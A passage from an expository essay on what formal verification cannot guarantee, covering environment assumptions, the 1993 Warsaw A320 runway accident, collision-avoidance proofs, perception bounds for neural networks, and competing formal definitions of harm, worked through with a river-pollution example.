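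The score averaged the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of faulty pairs caught. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the formal language. Given a list of harmless rewrites and common errors, it scored between 83.0% and 88.9%. The two-step method scored between 87.9% and 93.1%. When the translating model could see the requirement, the share of faulty pairs caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, presumably because the requirement tended to bias the translation toward what it said.

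Most of the improvement came from accepting more faithful statements. For the proof assistant Lean, the two-step method caught 88.4% of the faulty pairs, while the single model with the list caught 95.9%, so someone worried mainly about false assurance might prefer the simpler method for Lean. The strongest judge that Amster and colleagues tried gained almost nothing from the translation, although they tested that judge only in a variant that also gave it the formal statement. The statements were also short, and many of the faulty ones were plain negations of the original, which are easy to catch, so a specification that runs to thousands of lines would be a harder test.

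Having two people or models formalise the same requirement separately can reveal ambiguity. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, the solver may return a case on which they differ, and either at least one formula is wrong or the requirement has more than one reading. One system that Amster and colleagues cite does something similar with statutes. It translates the formal version into English, formalises that English, and has a solver compare the two formulas. This kind of check cannot detect a misunderstanding that both versions share, which is a particular concern when the same language model writes both.

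A model used as the only judge can also approve faulty specifications. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that had failed concrete tests, it approved 49. Combining methods helps because they tend to miss different errors, and testing a specification on a concrete case does not depend on anyone's reading of the formula.

No combination of these methods can establish that a specification matches what people intended, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge about their own checks. Each method compares the formula with something else that a person or a model produced, such as a broken program, an example, an English sentence or another formula, and both may leave out the same thing. For example, a specification could pass every check as a version of "the day's recorded releases must total at most 100 kg", and the fish could still die in a dry summer because neither the specification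 nor the sentence mentions the river's flow.

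## The assumptions that connect a proof to the physical world

Some cars release the handbrake automatically when the driver wants to set off. The controller cannot sense what the driver wants, but it can sense engine speed, so its designers might specify that the brake releases whenever the engine speeds up. *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's essay on the work of the software engineer Michael Jackson, gives this example and points out that the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. A car standing on a hill with its engine running could therefore roll away on a hot day, even though the controller met its specification.

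Jackson and Pamela Zave set out a general way to describe such failures in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". The requirement R is a condition on the world, here that the brake releases when the driver wants to set off and holds at all other times. The specification S relates the signals that the machine receives to the signals that it sends. The environment assumptions W are statements about everything else, such as "the engine speeds up only when the driver wants to set off". The designers then have to show that

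W ∧ S ⇒ R,

which means that wherever the assumptions are true and the machine satisfies its specification, the requirement holds too. In the handbrake example this implication is valid, but W is false.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, described a specification as a restricted form of requirement that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing more about its environment. This makes it possible to divide the work, but the programmer may then have no way of noticing that the assumptions about the environment (W) are wrong.

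A proof checker can verify that the code satisfies the specification S, and that S and the assumptions about the world W together imply the requirement R. Neither proof is evidence that W is true. If W contradicts itself, it implies every requirement, including both that the fish in the river live and that they die.

Van Lamsweerde separates laws of nature, which always hold, from two kinds of assumption that can fail. One is a hypothesis, such as "handbrakes are never used below −50°". The other, which he calls an expectation, concerns what people will do, for example that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator. The machine cannot enforce an expectation, so someone may have to write procedures or train people to make it true. He also follows Jackson in asking for a "designation" of each basic term, a statement of what it refers to in the world. In the discharge example,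 the designation of s is "the kilograms released today", and a meter has to keep s equal to that amount.

### A meter that reads low

Suppose no more than 100 kg may enter the river in a day. The specification s ≤ 100, where s is the recorded total, implies this only if the recorded total is at least as large as the real one. If the meter reads 10% low, a recorded 100 kg means that about 111 kg (100/0.9) entered the river. The proof that s ≤ 100 is still valid, because it doesn't depend on the meter's accuracy.

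The fish may still survive. At the river's normal flow of 1 billion litres a day, 111 kg gives a concentration of 0.11 mg per litre, well below the lethal limit of 0.2. If the flow halves and the meter is accurate, the concentration reaches exactly 0.2, which is not above the limit. If the flow halves and the meter is faulty, it reaches 0.22 and the fish die. Someone who examined the two faults separately could conclude that both were harmless.

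A proof that the fish live therefore needs an assumption that covers both. Let the meter record at least a fraction 1 − e of what the plant releases, and let the river carry at least V litres a day. The plant then releases at most 100/(1 − e) kg, and the concentration stays at or below 0.2 mg per litre if (1 − e)V is at least 500 million litres. For a meter that reads up to 10% low, V has to be at least 556 million. (W must also state that the pollutant mixes evenly and that nobody upstream is adding more.)

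An engineer who cannot replace the meter can lower the limit on the recorded total to 90 kg, so that at most 100 kg enters the river. This works if 10% is the largest error, which the engineer has to check against a better meter. The check may need repeating, because a meter that was accurate in spring can drift by autumn.

### The accident at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes how the aircraft was supposed to stop using wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and put weight on the wheels. Thrust reversers direct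 the engines' thrust forwards. Deploying either in flight could be disastrous, so the control logic kept both locked until its inputs indicated that the aircraft was on the ground.

The evidence came from the landing gear. The spoilers could extend if the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both main legs were turning faster than 72 knots. With c for "compressed" and w for wheel speed, the condition was

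(c_left ∧ c_right) ∨ (w_left > 72 ∧ w_right > 72).

The reversers required both shock absorbers to be compressed, whatever the wheel speed. The wheel brakes required wheel speed at both main legs to exceed 80% of a computer-calculated reference speed. The spoiler logic depended on the environment assumption that an aircraft rolling along a runway soon compresses both shock absorbers or spins up both sets of wheels.

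The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached faster than usual. The tower had reported a moderate wind with a headwind component, but a weather front was passing. At touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot landed with the right wing low to counter the crosswind. The right main landing gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, but the left shock absorber did not register the ground until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m.

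Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, used load calculations to explain why the logic took so long. At 149 knots, shortly after touchdown, the wings were still supporting about 49.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed almost 59. That left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear, and compressing both shock absorbers takes 12.6. Even a level landing would have delayed the spoilers by about four seconds. The wheel-speed test did not help. There was standing water on the runway and three of the four main tyres had worn treads, so the tyres touching the runway aquaplaned, sliding over the water instead of spinning up normally. The left wheels could not spin up while they were clear of the runway.

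The logic nevertheless worked as specified. The investigators found that the aircraft was serviceable, and the spoilers were fully extended two seconds after the left shock absorber registered ground contact. A proof that the code implemented the stated conditions could have been correct.

The designers needed the landing gear readings to support two inferences. The first was that if the readings meet the condition, the aircraft is on the ground, which would keep the spoilers from extending in flight. The second was that if the aircraft is on the ground, the readings soon meet the condition, which would make the spoilers extend promptly after landing. Only the second inference failed at Warsaw. The landing killed two people even though the system satisfied "the spoilers never extend in flight", a safety property in the formal sense, throughout.

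The crew had no way to override the lock. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override, which would have made the pilots' judgement part of W. However, it listed the crew's decisions first among the causes, because they continued the landing with too much speed and tailwind when they could still have climbed away and tried again. It named the design of the braking logic and gaps in the operating manual as influences on their actions.

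The assumptions already included one about how pilots would fly. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots to the approach speed in wind shear, while Airbus's own manual allowed 15. Leyman calculated that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal speed, three knots more than Lufthansa's limit and eight more than Airbus's. At a height of 50 feet, this aircraft was flying 29 knots too fast.

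Leyman estimated that the aircraft needed 3,160 m to stop. Changing only one factor at a time, he estimated 2,745 m if the logic had accepted one main leg and the nose wheel as evidence, and 2,700 m if the approach speed had been within the Lufthansa limit. Both distances are only slightly shorter than the runway, and Leyman had to guess some of the aerodynamic values. He had also worked on the A320's landing gear, so he had a personal stake in how people judged it. His conclusion that it was not useful to single out one cause seems fair on these figures.

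People who agreed on the facts still disagreed about whether this was a software fault. *Wondering about Mishaps with Computer-Based Flight Control* (Ladkin, 1996) recounts the argument. Ladkin had suggested that it might be a failure of requirements specification. Peter Mellor, a specialist in software safety, thought that a "software bug" was just a design fault in software, and pointed out that a switch needing less load would have been as good a remedy as new code. Leyman replied that no design can tolerate every misuse. In Zave and Jackson's terms, S held, W was false and R failed. The remaining dispute was over whether programmers, landing-gear engineers or pilots were responsible for making W true.

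### Whether a proof can be about a machine at all

Two philosophical arguments from the 1980s conclude that this problem affects every proof about a computer system, not only badly designed ones. In 1985 Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued that a program that acts in the world relies on a model of the world, which picks out some objects and properties. Every model must leave things out to be useful. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification, and both are written in the model's terms. No comparable theory covers the relation between the model and the world. But the program's actions affect the world itself, including the parts that the model leaves out. He concluded that a program can be proved correct and still do the wrong thing. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) summarize his conclusion in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, writing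 that correctness within a model cannot establish that the model represents the world adequately.

In one of Smith's examples, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a missile attack in 1960 after its radar picked up echoes from the rising moon. The echoes were real, but the assumption about what could produce them was wrong.

In 1988, the philosopher of science James Fetzer argued that program verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee how a program performs. A mathematical proof concerns abstract objects, and its conclusion follows from its axioms. A program can also be read as an abstract object, but people run it to make a physical machine do something. What the machine will do is an empirical question, which observation can answer only fallibly. Any argument that the machine will behave correctly must therefore include an unproved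 premise about the machine.

Verification researchers replied, some angrily, that Fetzer had attacked a claim they did not make. They already took their proofs to be about mathematical descriptions, and valued them for removing errors from those descriptions. Others pointed out that his argument applies to all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also has to assume that the steel has the strength listed in the tables, and engineers still rely on these calculations. A practical reply was to prove more layers of the system, as seL4's developers did when they turned their assumption about the compiler into a theorem.

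These replies accept Fetzer's conclusion but dispute how much it matters, which depends on how reliable the unproved premise is. For a processor, the premise is usually very reliable, because manufacturers make millions of copies of the same design, test them heavily and control their operating conditions. Even CompCert's mistake about the PowerPC processor concerned a documented limit, so the developers could correct the mistake. There is no comparable documentation for a river or a wet runway. Smith's argument is therefore more serious for anyone who wants to prove that a system does no harm, because it concerns premises about the places where the harm would happen.

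Both arguments show that proof alone cannot establish W, but for some systems, measurement and long experience give good reasons to accept it.

### Minimum separation in the air

Aircraft collision avoidance is one of the best cases. ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing in the 2010s, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers did not have to define harm because aviation already uses the idea of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Two aircraft that collide must first come that close, so a proof that they never do also rules out a collision between them. The rule also forbids many encounters in which nobody would have been hurt.

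In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues calculated the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice keeps the aircraft apart. They proved the result with a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their basic model assumed that the other aircraft keeps a straight course at constant speed and that the pilot follows the advice with at least a certain vertical acceleration.

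In a simplified version of this calculation, two aircraft fly towards each other at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet per second. One pilot is advised to climb and accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. After t seconds the aircraft has gained ½ × 8 × t² feet, so it needs five seconds to gain 100 feet. The two come 5,000 feet closer in that time and must still be 500 feet apart at the end, so the advice is safe only if it comes when they are at least 5,500 feet apart. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, that distance rises to 10,500 feet. If the other aircraft climbs at the same rate, the two stay at the same height and the advice is unsafe at any distance.

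Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advice given by the then-current version of ACAS X. They found conflicts in which a pilot who followed the advice could come too close to the other aircraft even under the model's favourable assumptions. The aircraft would not necessarily have collided, since the system keeps updating its advice and may correct it in time. But developers can use these conflicts to identify situations to examine, which would be hard to find by random simulation if they are rare.

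The assumptions in the proof about the aircraft collision avoidance system are credible because the motion of an aircraft over a few seconds obeys well-understood physics and instruments measure height and distance well. The weakest assumption is that pilots will follow the system's instructions. In 2002, two aircraft carrying an earlier system approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. The system told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

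The rule also covers only one kind of harm. A proof about separation does not address injury to an unbelted passenger who hits the ceiling during a sudden descent, or a collision with a third aircraft that the model leaves out.

### Objects that no formula defines

Height and distance are numbers, so a formula can refer to them directly. A self-driving car also has to recognise pedestrians, and nobody knows how to define "pedestrian" as a condition on the pixels of an image. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, far too many to label individually. Engineers therefore train neural networks on a set of labelled examples, but the set specifies the right answer only for the images in it.

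One answer from formal methods is to specify the behaviour of the whole car rather than the classifier. The requirement might be that the car never touches anything while it is moving, which can be stated without defining a pedestrian. Engineers can then work out what the classifier has to get right. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 15²/(2 × 6), or just under 19 m, if the brakes act at once. A classifier that overlooks a cyclist 200 m ahead has not yet endangered anyone, and one that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist does no harm if the car brakes for both. The dangerous error is failing to detect an object before the car is too close to avoid it.

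This makes the search for dangerous errors much smaller, but it moves the undefined term from S to W and does not remove it. The proof now assumes that the network detects every object in the car's path soon enough, and checking that for all images would require a formula for the images that contain such an object. "Anything" is also too broad, because a car that brakes as hard for a plastic bag as for a child may cause a crash behind it. To treat them differently, the specification needs categories again. Finally, the proof has to assume limits on how people move, because no moving car can satisfy the requirement if a pedestrian may step out at any moment and at any distance.

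According to Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his team first assume that the vehicle would be safe if it perceived its surroundings perfectly. They then determine how much error the perception system introduces, using what they call a perception contract to bound it. The article compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, where a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit.

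Let d be the true distance to an obstacle, m the network's estimate and e the largest error. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the assumption W is that |m − d| ≤ e. If the controller keeps m at or above 10 + e metres, then d is at least 10 metres. The lower limit of 90 kg for a faulty flow meter uses the same idea. Mitra's team used this reasoning to prove properties of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for aircraft, and their proofs don't depend on how the network works inside.

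They do depend on the network staying within the bound, and Mitra offers only a statistical guarantee that it will. If a network exceeds its bound on one image in a million, a camera that takes 30 images a second would produce such an image about every nine hours. One bad image may not matter, because the next arrives a thirtieth of a second later, but fog or glare can spoil many in a row. A statistical estimate also applies only to conditions like those in which the engineers collected their data.

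The method suits quantities such as the distance from the centre of a lane, where an error has a size. It is less clear how to apply it when the network fails to detect an object, such as an obstacle on a runway, because detection first requires a yes-or-no answer and a wrong "no" has no comparable size. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, which has worked with Mitra, divided landing into two tasks, aligning the aircraft with the runway and making sure that the runway is clear. The improvement he reported in simulation was in alignment.

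### Gaps in the model and gaps in the requirement

Krentsel and colleagues divide the failures a proof cannot detect into two groups. A model gap is a difference between the conditions the proof allows for and those the system runs in. For instance, a proof that a database survives a power cut may assume that the disk stores data on command, but some disks do not. A requirement gap is a difference between the written requirement and what the people responsible for the system want. They may have left something out, used a word that different teams understand differently, or changed their minds.

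Under this division, the faulty flow meter and the landing gear at Warsaw are both examples of model gaps. A machine-checked proof closes neither kind of gap, and narrowing one does not necessarily narrow the other. For example, a plant's operators could have a perfect description of the river and still not know that the neighbours also object to the smell.

The paper argues that in an open and changing world, nobody can certify that either gap is closed. Adding detail to a model, or replacing it with a complete formal specification of the surroundings, produces another model, which raises the same question of whether the gap is closed. This also applies to proposals for proving general AI systems safe against a model of the world. Written requirements cannot anticipate all of people's judgements, because people often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it.

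A requirement and a model can both be complete in exceptional cases, where people agree to limit the intention and the conditions. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where the only goal is to output (x + y) mod 256 for each of the 65,536 pairs of inputs under fixed rules of logic. If someone also cares about the circuit's speed or temperature, both the requirement and the model need extending, and new gaps can appear.

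The same failure can belong to different gaps depending on how the requirement was written. Suppose the meter is accurate but the river's flow falls to a quarter of its normal level. A release of 100 kg then gives 0.4 mg per litre, and the fish die. If the requirement was "the fish live" and the proof assumed normal flow, this is a model gap, and a gauge in the river could have revealed it. If the requirement was "at most 100 kg enters the river each day", the plant met it and every assumption in the proof was true. Gauge readings would not have contradicted the proof, and the regulator would have to change the requirement.

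## Formal definitions of harm and the cases that test them

On a normal day, the discharge controller can release its full 100 kg without killing any fish. In a drought that cuts the river's flow to 200 million litres, the same 100 kg produces a concentration of 0.5 mg per litre, two and a half times the lethal level, and the fish die. The recorded total s is the same on both days, so no rule about s alone can distinguish them.

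Adding the river's flow to the description lets the rule limit concentration. If F is the flow in millions of litres, s kilograms give s/F mg per litre, so the rule could be s/F ≤ 0.2. But a limit on concentration doesn't settle every question about harm, such as whether the plant harmed the fish if a factory upstream would have killed them an hour later. Several researchers have therefore tried to define harm itself precisely enough for a program to check.

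### Conditions that a planner must not disturb

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) started from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. They wanted a version that could be used by a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. In one of their examples, a user asks a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

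Let W₀ describe the world at the start, and let W₁ to Wₙ describe it after each of the plan's n actions. Let C(f) be the condition "file f still exists or has a copy on tape". A plan satisfies the constraint dont-disturb(C) if, for every file f and every step j,

C(f) in W₀ ⇒ C(f) in Wⱼ.

The weaker constraint restore(C) applies only at the end of the plan. If C was true at the start, it must be true in Wₙ, unless the goal requires it to be false. For instance, an agent may uncompress files while it works if it compresses them again afterwards. Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's orders, which take priority over restore constraints. If deleting a file would break a dont-disturb constraint, the planner can copy the file to tape first. If it finds no such remedy, it has to look for another plan or refuse the request.

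For any given file, dont-disturb is an ordinary safety property, and induction can prove it. It forbids only new violations, so dont-disturb constraints never conflict with one another, but they also don't prevent an existing violation from getting worse. Let C be "the concentration is at most 0.2 mg per litre". If a factory upstream has already raised the concentration to 0.21, C is false at the start and the plant may release any amount. A stricter constraint could forbid the plant to raise the concentration above its starting level, but then the plant could release nothing into a clean river.

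Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that its actions have fully predictable effects, and that nothing else, such as the weather or a second factory, changes the world. Under these assumptions the agent causes every change, so there is no need to determine who caused it.

### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely discussed philosophical definition of harm, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this definition into a formula. The formula needs a causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its direct causes and from background factors, such as a patient's genes. The model can be used to rerun a case with the same background factors and a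 different action.

Suppose an agent takes action a and the outcome is y. Let ā be a default action, chosen for comparison, and let U measure how well off the person is. In its simplest form, the harm is

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)).

The sum covers every outcome y* that the default action might have produced, and P is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. The max assigns zero to cases in which the default would have been worse, so they cannot offset harm in other cases.

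Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it. If the default is no treatment, its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The multiplication assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have survived untreated and patients who would have died. A trial cannot test this, because no patient both receives the treatment and goes without it. The harm would be zero if treatment 2 killed only patients who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if it killed only patients who would have survived. The trial data fit all of these cases, so the answer depends on the causal model.

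Harm in this sense is a hyperproperty, because it compares the actual run with another run that did not happen. A prover can still check it by examining two copies of the model side by side. For the river, both copies have the same flow F and the same upstream release of u kg, but only one includes the plant's release of q kg. The plant harms the fish if they die in that copy and live in the other, which happens when

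u ≤ 0.2F < u + q.

In the drought, with F = 200 and no upstream release, this becomes 0 ≤ 40 < 100, so the plant harms the fish. In normal flow, 0.2F is 200, which is not below 100, so the plant does not harm them.

Richens and colleagues also proved a limit on objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the best-scoring action needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would serve the person at least as well and do less harm. Retraining the agent after the change does not help. The theorem does not show how likely such changes are.

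To choose between actions, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how much extra weight harm receives. They tested this on a statistical model, fitted to data from randomised trials, that predicts how much a daily dose of the antipsychotic aripiprazole reduces symptoms. The default was no drug. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with λ = 0 and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the top of this range, small improvements in symptoms came with large increases in harm, and a lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the benefit.

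"Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms ended up worse than they would have been without the drug. The utility function covers only symptoms, so a side effect such as weight gain would not count as harm. The model also assumes that the same random factors would affect a patient at either dose, which the trials could not confirm. The experiment therefore shows that counting harm can change a decision with little loss of benefit, but it does not establish the right dose.

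### Causing someone to fall below a default

The philosopher Ben Bradley doubts that any definition of harm will work. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes him calling the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" that people should replace with better-behaved ones. He considered two objections to the comparative account especially serious. Under that account, an event does no harm if something else would have caused the same loss anyway, and every failure to benefit someone counts as a harm.

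Beckers and colleagues tried to meet both objections by adding a broader test of causation and a default level of wellbeing, d. With u(o) for the person's wellbeing in outcome o, an action x harms her if two conditions hold:

H1: u(o) < d, so the actual outcome leaves her below the default.

H2: for some alternative action x′ and some outcome o′ with u(o) < u(o′), x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

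In the causal test, the modeller replaces x with x′ and may hold some other variables fixed at their actual values. If the outcome then becomes o′, x was a cause. The simpler comparative test holds no other variables fixed.

In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, the same researchers gave harm a size. Relative to one alternative, it is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

and the harm of the action is the largest such value over all the alternatives. If someone has a wellbeing of 0.2, could have had 0.9 and has a default of 0.6, the harm is 0.4. The shortfall from 0.9 to 0.6 counts only as a missed benefit.

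### Harms that would have happened anyway

In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a cannonball hits his body, and it would have killed him if he had still been alive. He would have died either way, so under the comparative account the heart attack did not harm him.

Similarly, the plant's release could kill the fish at noon on a drought day, an hour before a lethal release arrives from upstream. The fish would have been dead by evening even without the plant, so comparing evening outcomes gives a harm of zero. Beckers and colleagues would add a variable for "the upstream release kills the fish", which is false because the fish were already dead. If the modeller holds that variable at false and removes the plant's release, the fish live. The plant therefore caused their deaths and, if the default is living fish, harmed them.

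Richens and colleagues reach the same answer by leaving some causal paths out of the comparison, such as the effect of one thief's action on another's. Beckers and colleagues object that the definition does not determine which paths to leave out, which gives the modeller too much freedom to adjust the result.

However, Richens and colleagues argue that some such choice is unavoidable. In one case, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. They expect most people to say that the thief harmed Bob but that the shooter did not harm the captive. The two cases have the same causal equations and the same ranking of outcomes, so a formula that uses only the equations and the ranking cannot give both answers.

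A definition that holds variables fixed can also classify a decision as harmful when it seems not to be. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried to help, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead, so the officer could not have saved him. But if the modeller holds fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have worked, and the officer's decision counts as a harm.

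Weld and Etzioni's rule avoids the problem because it does not depend on what would otherwise have happened. If the plant's release makes "the concentration is at most 0.2" false at noon, the plant has broken the constraint regardless of what arrives at one o'clock. This may be enough for preventing harm, since a controller has to decide before anyone knows what will come from upstream, but deciding who should pay for the fish requires the harder definitions.

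### Failing to help

Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. On a literal reading of the comparative account, Batman harmed Robin, because Robin would have been better off with the clubs. Richens and colleagues find no harm if the default action is keeping the clubs. Beckers and colleagues get the same result by setting Robin's default wellbeing at its level without the clubs.

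In Beckers and colleagues' next example, Batman doesn't tip a waiter. The causal structure is the same as in the golf clubs example, and the utilities can be the same too. Many people would say he harmed the waiter if this happened in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. The definition can therefore distinguish the two cases only by their defaults, which come from local custom.

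Whether the plant does harm could also depend on the choice of default. Suppose it owns a filter that could remove another factory's pollutant from the river, and it leaves the filter off while the fish die. The plant harmed the fish if the default is to run the filter, but only failed to help them if the default is to leave it off. Measuring the river can't determine which default applies, though a permit or contract might.

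If harm is measured against a default level of wellbeing, someone can count as harming a person they owed nothing. In a case from Richens and colleagues, Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding one of them. For the robbery to count as harm, Bob's default level must be higher than his wellbeing after it. But the same level applies to Alice's choice, so she counts as harming him too. A default action avoids this problem because it can be set separately for Alice and Eve.

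### Treatments with side effects

Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug. Beckers and colleagues argue that the obvious default action is to follow the guidelines, as the doctor did, so Richens's formula would find no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison and need not be the right action. Someone asking whether the drug harmed the patient should compare giving the drug with giving no drug.

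The two teams also disagree about how much harm the two treatments for the deadly disease do. Beckers and colleagues take a cured patient as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those who would have died of the disease anyway. Of patients given treatment 1, 20% die, and 80% of those would have survived treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. In Richens's analysis, treatment 2 harms 10% of patients and treatment 1 harms none.

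Both analyses favour treatment 1, but they differ on the baseline for measuring harm. Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment, as drug trials usually do. Beckers and colleagues object that, on this baseline, leaving everyone untreated harms nobody and so looks better than treatment 2. The objection works against an agent that only minimises harm, but Richens's agent also counts benefits. If survival is worth 1, no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 2 to no treatment when λ is below 3. At λ = 100, as in the drug experiment, it would leave patients untreated if treatment 2 were the only one available.

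The choice of default can reverse a decision even when the medical facts stay the same. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can stay on a drug that keeps her stable or have surgery that will probably cure her but might kill her. If the default is full health, staying on the drug counts as a harm, and a small surgical risk may be worth taking. If the default is her present condition, only the surgery can harm her, so minimising harm means staying on the drug.

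### Small risks to many people

The philosopher Alastair Norcross compared a single premature death, moderate headaches for five million people, and a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people. He argued that most people consider the death worse than the headaches, and the headaches worse than the risk, since people will accept the small risk of driving to a pharmacy for a headache pill. They also consider the risk worse than the death if a poisonous gas causes the risk. These judgments form a cycle, so assigning a single number to each harm cannot reproduce them all.

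If we add up expected harms, five million one-in-a-million risks of death amount to five expected deaths, which is worse than one. But adding up harms also implies that enough headaches outweigh a death, which Norcross thinks most people reject.

Beckers and colleagues suggest that the cycle is an illusion, which arises because people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the risk of gas, which is new and frightening. They model this with a function w that adjusts each probability before it is multiplied by the harm. In another of their examples, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash per trip, and driving 20% slower halves that risk. With the utilities they assign, driving slower has higher expected utility, but most people prefer to drive at the limit. Setting w to zero for such small probabilities reproduces that preference.

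Rounding small risks down to zero may describe how people choose, but it would be a dangerous rule for a carmaker to build into a specification. Over ten million trips, the cars would kill about ten people at the speed limit and five at the slower speed, yet the specification would treat the two speeds as equally safe.

People also care about who bears the harm. Beckers and colleagues add a penalty when a group's average harm exceeds the whole population's by more than a threshold, but someone has to list the groups and choose the threshold and the penalty. Weld and Etzioni's constraints cannot represent this case because each action in their planner has a single, known outcome.

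### What a person has to supply

Before a machine can check that the plant harms no fish, someone has to supply a causal model of the river and a utility function. If that function assigns 1 to a living fish and 0 to a dead one, a concentration that leaves fish alive but infertile counts as harmless.

The comparison also needs a baseline. Releasing 100 kg on the drought day counts as harmful if the baseline is no release, but not if the baseline is the permitted 100 kg, because the two runs being compared are then identical. A plant could therefore obtain a valid proof that it never harms fish just by choosing the permitted release as its baseline.

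Whether an injury counts as "strict harm" can also depend on which actions the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its driver, Bob, needs up to ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence, which injures him less severely than the crash would have. If the model includes only "steer into the fence" and "do nothing", the injury is a harm but not a strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have left Bob worse off. Bob claims he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert Bob" to the model makes the injury a strict harm.

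Both teams regard this dependence on inputs as an advantage, because it shows exactly where people disagree. That would help a court, but in a proof the most disputed decisions come before the checking starts. Even once those are made, deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general under Beckers and colleagues' definition, although they expect practical models to be small enough to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since even their drug model has a continuous range of doses.

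### The claim that harm cannot be completely specified

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(O) is the amount of uncertainty about a variable O, measured in bits. The mutual information I(O; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows S. Let O be the correct classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let S be the specification. Young's premise is that something outside the specification determines what is harmful, and the claimed theorem is that

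I(O; S) < H(O).

Young only sketches a proof, arguing that O contains information missing from S because O is external, whereas a perfect specification would determine O completely. But people can record external facts exactly. If a clerk writes the result of a fair coin toss in a notebook, the coin is outside the notebook, yet the entropy of the result and its mutual information with the written record are both 1 bit. By definition, I(O; S) equals H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains once S is known, so the inequality I(O; S) < H(O) holds only if some uncertainty remains, which is what the proof was supposed to show.

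A short follow-up, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), adds the condition that H(O) is greater than zero. It derives the result from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. This implies that the mutual information cannot exceed H(O), but not that it must be smaller. The coin toss satisfies the new condition and is still a counterexample.

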